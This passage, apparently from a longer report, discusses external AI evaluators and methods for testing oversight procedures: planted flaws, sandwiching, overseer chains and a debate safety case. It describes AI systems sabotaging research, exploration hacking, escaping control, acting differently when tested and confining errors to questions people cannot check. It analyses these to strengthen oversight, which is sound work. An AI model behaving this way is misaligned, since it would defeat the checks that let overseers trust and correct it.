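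Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model could do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. The reasons are good, but Apollo Research has an interest in making this case because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

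According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some of it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

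These terms address some of the weaknesses in the two accident cases. NASA's senior officials relied on summaries, but METR's staff can look at the underlying records. They can also examine the work itself, not just the system for controlling it. But access helps only if it is used, and QinetiQ didn't read the BAE reports it had. METR's staff need time to use their access, and six people can examine only a small part of what a large AI company does.

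Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic published the terms, argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, because a company would find it embarrassing to end the arrangement after a critical report, but it doesn't make METR any more socially independent.

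OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Bank examiners have stronger powers than any of these evaluators. METR, for example, depends on Anthropic's consent for its access, and its main power is to publish what it finds. US law entitles bank examiners to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its conduct. Yet JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had given its regulator incomplete information about the trades, and that the regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs.

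## How to test an argument that a procedure should work

JPMorgan, NASA and the Nimrod's safety reviewers all had informal reasons to think their checks would work. A mathematical proof is a much stronger reason, but it can fail too. OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that outsiders can't read them and the recipient can detect tampering. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that it was secure as long as the cipher inside it was. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009.

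In autumn 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that someone who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another that the recipient would accept as genuine. Cryptographers had studied OCB2 extensively and widely trusted it because of its proofs. Inoue and Minematsu trusted it too, and were rereading the proofs partly to learn from them when they noticed a small gap. They tried several times to repair it before realising that it led to an attack. Within three weeks, two other researchers had gone further and recovered whole messages. ISO removed OCB2 from its standards in 2019.

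*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traces the failure to a component called XEX*. It can scramble a block of text in two ways, and it is secure only if nobody uses both with the same setting. An attacker could make OCB2 break that rule by altering an encrypted message and passing it off as a shorter one. The proof had missed this case. Tests with ordinary messages would not have exposed the flaw, because OCB2 handled those correctly.

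An argument that a procedure should work can fail in three ways. It can contain an error, as the proofs of OCB2's security and of the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem did. It can be valid but leave out something that matters, as when Condorcet's formula treats jurors as independent even though they heard the same misleading witness. Or the real system can differ from the one the argument describes, as when QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. A proof checker such as Lean can find errors in a proof, but testing whether the assumptions hold for the real system requires measurement.

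### Testing the components

Suppose each of the reviewer's twenty assistants answers one question about the safety report, and the verdict is right only if all twenty answers are. On a standard test, the assistants are right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, all twenty answers will be right 67% of the time. But one in ten of the reviewer's real questions is vaguely worded, and the assistants get only 60% of those right. Their accuracy on real questions is then about 94%, and the chance that all twenty answers are right falls to 30%. To discover this, experts have to grade the assistants' answers to a sample of questions from real reviews.

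A component's general ability can poorly predict how well it does a particular job. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one Qwen debater solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, yet debate didn't help that judge. A larger Qwen debater solved only 8.5 points more than its judge, and debate helped considerably. The benefit depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at assessing solutions and whether the judge checked the critic's claims, so Elasky and colleagues propose measuring both before anyone relies on a debate. This test is sensible, but their evidence for it comes from five pairs of models, and they didn't try it on fuzzier tasks.

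Two components can each do well on such a test and still fail together. To measure this, researchers can give both the same questions and count the joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs. If each component is wrong with probability p, and both are wrong together with probability q, the correlation of their errors is

(q − p²)/(p(1 − p)).

Suppose two assistants each miss 100 out of 1,000 known flaws. If their misses were independent, they would have about 10 in common. If they have 50 in common, the correlation between their misses is about 0.44.

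Bowkis and colleagues warn that findings can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them seem related. They imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models behave, and that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Suppose each paper's result is certain if the model is honest and has a 50% chance of appearing if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 1,024 times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten results would appear whether or not the model is scheming. The results are then only about ten times as likely if the model is honest.

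### Planting faults

Nobody knows how many flaws a real safety report contains, but researchers can test review methods by adding known flaws. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to catch them with AI help. This would show which errors get through and which review methods work best.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose someone plants 50 flaws in the safety report, and the assistants find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 20 are about 80% of the total, so about five remain. If the assistants catch only half of the real flaws, 20 remain. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes people overlook, and people may not think of planting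 those either. Assistants that suspect a test may also search more carefully than usual.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had one AI model hide a fault in a program and another look for it. The altered program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong result on an input that the saboteur chose. Stronger saboteurs won more often, but only because more of their faults met both conditions. Inspectors found those faults as easily whether the saboteur was strong or weak. That is mildly reassuring, although Engels and colleagues note that many of the faults would have been obvious to a person.

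### Sandwiching

Even if every component does well, the whole procedure may reach wrong verdicts. Sandwiching tests the whole procedure on questions that experts can answer. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the design.

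1. Non-experts use the procedure to get reliable answers from the model, without any help from experts.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the answers are good.
3. Experts grade the result.
4. Researchers change the procedure and start again.

The aim is a procedure that non-experts get right on the first attempt, because no experts will be available to grade systems that surpass everyone. In one example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has read both good research and bad advice. They are not allowed to ask a doctor or consult the medical literature.

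Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version that used answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered 100 difficult exam questions, and five others answered 100 questions about short stories that they had too little time to read. People who could chat with an AI model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. These results come from four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each task who did far better without help than the others and so didn't count as a non-expert.

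In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for some of the gains. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% of the others right, this strategy scores 79% without anyone catching a mistake by the model. The strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

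Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 had answered with 75% accuracy. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. The arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A sandwiching test should therefore compare the procedure with simply accepting the model's answer.

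In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The reviewer might therefore do better to ask each assistant for the data behind a suspected flaw before asking for its opinion.

Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but can't fully specify what they need or verify what they get. Evidence from real use is harder to find. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

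### Chains of overseers

A sandwiching experiment tests one gap in ability, but plans such as iterated amplification need each generation of overseers to judge a stronger one. Engels and colleagues estimated how success changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

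1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points above its opponent wins about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, then compared these ratings with its general ability. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat below some minimum ability, rise steadily above it, and level off once a player could do no better.

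The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, assuming the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find the hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

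A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in Debate, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector.

In a chain, the first overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which checks the next one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success. Suppose the final system is 1,200 points stronger than the first overseer, and the game gives an overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, their formula gives these results.

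| Number of steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 7 | 97% | 83% |
| 12 | 98% | 81% |

Smaller steps help until the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit. If the game gives overseers no advantage over equally able opponents, they are likely to lose at every step, and a longer chain only makes failure more likely. So before building a chain, developers need evidence that an overseer can usually beat an equally able opponent.

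Even a good chain can fail if developers rely on it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that none has escaped falls below half after seven generations.

These figures show how the parts of the problem relate, but they don't predict what will happen with real systems. The games were simple, and the opponents misbehaved only because researchers told them to. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but in a real chain, a flaw that one overseer misses in the next could affect how that next overseer judges its own successor.

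### A safety case for debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote out the premises of a structural argument so that others could test them. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. The system works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends out a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. Developers train the system through debate and continue this training while they use it. The argument that this is safe has four premises:

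1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters who use those strategies give mostly right answers.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. A small number of errors can't cause a disaster.

The evidence for the premise about training is thin. Players can compute good strategies efficiently in some simple games, but debate between language models is far more complicated. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. To test Alice for this, developers could stop training her and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward barely fell, that would be evidence that she had not been holding back. But Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to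 rule out exploration hacking. Guan and Hou's discouraging results from training prover-estimator debaters are another reason to doubt the premise.

The premise about right answers is harder to test because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process in which people judge every possible line of argument and counterargument. Theorems about debate support the claim that the two would give nearly the same answers. The imaginary process would also have to give the right answers, which requires people to judge without systematic error. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how well people judge, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. Small errors must also leave the conclusion unchanged, but the sketch gives no evidence that they do. Prover-estimator debate is meant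 to reject arguments that fail this condition. Rejecting them makes the system less useful but not less safe.

Continued training supports the premise about the error rate, provided that developers set up the training correctly and update the system often enough. The premise about disasters depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are harmful, and successful sabotage takes ten harmful actions. If harmful actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But the average would be the same if one run in ten contained ten harmful actions and the others contained none, which is how a system waiting for a good opportunity might behave.

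Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". It is still useful because it shows developers which evidence is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In other dangerous industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A sketch like Buhl and colleagues' could serve that purpose if developers used its gaps to decide what to test next.

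The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2021 that obfuscated arguments shouldn't discourage people from using debate. The physics problems in the human experiments were deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with physics doctorates. Leading physicists might have learned to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. The debaters also couldn't test predictions, and Ngo pointed out that people had argued for thousands of years but learned little outside mathematics until they began testing predictions. He thought it unrealistic to expect debate to bring out everything a model knows, since even cooperative human experts can't explain everything they know. But bringing out part of it would be useful, and detecting catastrophes should be easier than settling every subtle question.

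This is a good reason to research debate, but a weaker reason to rely on its verdicts. Predictions help most when someone can test them quickly and safely, but some of the most important claims in the safety report are about situations that nobody can safely create.

### Questions that nobody can check

The reviewer can make a similar list of premises and decide how to test each one.

| What the verdict depends on | How to test it |
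|---|---|
| The reviewer's questions cover everything that could make the report's conclusion wrong | Plant flaws that no single experiment reveals, such as a false assumption behind all of them |
| The assistants answer their questions correctly | Have experts grade a sample of answers from real reviews |
| The assistants don't all overlook the same flaws | Give them the same planted flaws and count how often they miss them together |
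| The reviewer combines the findings well | Repeat the review on old reports with known flaws, and compare the verdicts with the assistants' majority view |
| The reviewer can resist a misleading assistant | Tell one assistant to defend a false finding |
| The assistants work the same way when nobody is testing them | Compare their work when they do and don't suspect a test |
| Success on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones | No direct test |

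Most of these tests need hard questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but the people in the test can't. They also suggest using research projects that ended after the model's training data was collected, so that the model can't have learned the results.

Neither source can test the last premise directly, because that would require the right answers to questions nobody can check. Researchers can only measure how well success carries over from one set of checkable questions to another.

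The best argument that success on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones is that whether a question is checkable depends partly on people's abilities and tools. An assistant that can find a statistical mistake in an experiment people understand may use the same skill on one they don't. Researchers can also test this by treating some hard questions as uncheckable while they train and develop the procedure, predicting how well it will do, and only then looking at the answers. If their predictions are right many times, including for questions much harder than those used in training, they have some reason to trust the next prediction.

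Carlsmith thinks AI systems could do much of this work. People are fairly good at evaluating experimental research, because they can test its predictions. If AI systems learned to do such research reliably, they could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight and on how models generalise. The results could help people judge conceptual research, where experiments give less guidance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports the first part of this plan. In that study, AI systems worked on ten known faults in models. But public benchmarks or automated audits could measure success on those faults, and the paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

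The best argument against is that on uncheckable questions, training rewards whatever convinces the judge. Suppose the judge gives an answer a score U = V + D, where V is the answer's true quality and D is the judge's error. If V and D vary independently around zero in bell curves, with variances v and d, the expected quality of an answer with score U is

U × v/(v + d).

If the judge's errors have the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If their variance is ten times as large, as it might be on questions nobody can check, the expected quality is only 0.27. The more a model searches for high scores, the more it may exploit the judge's errors. If the assistants can tell which questions people are able to check, a dishonest one could limit its errors to the others.

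Rehearsals can partly address this objection if developers also withhold the right answers during training, because the model then faces the same pressure to convince the judge. But every rehearsal uses questions that someone can eventually answer, so success is better evidence for questions slightly beyond what experts can check than for questions far beyond it. It is also better evidence for a narrow finding about one experiment than for the safety report's overall conclusion, which depends on how all four hundred experiments relate to a model that has not yet been released.
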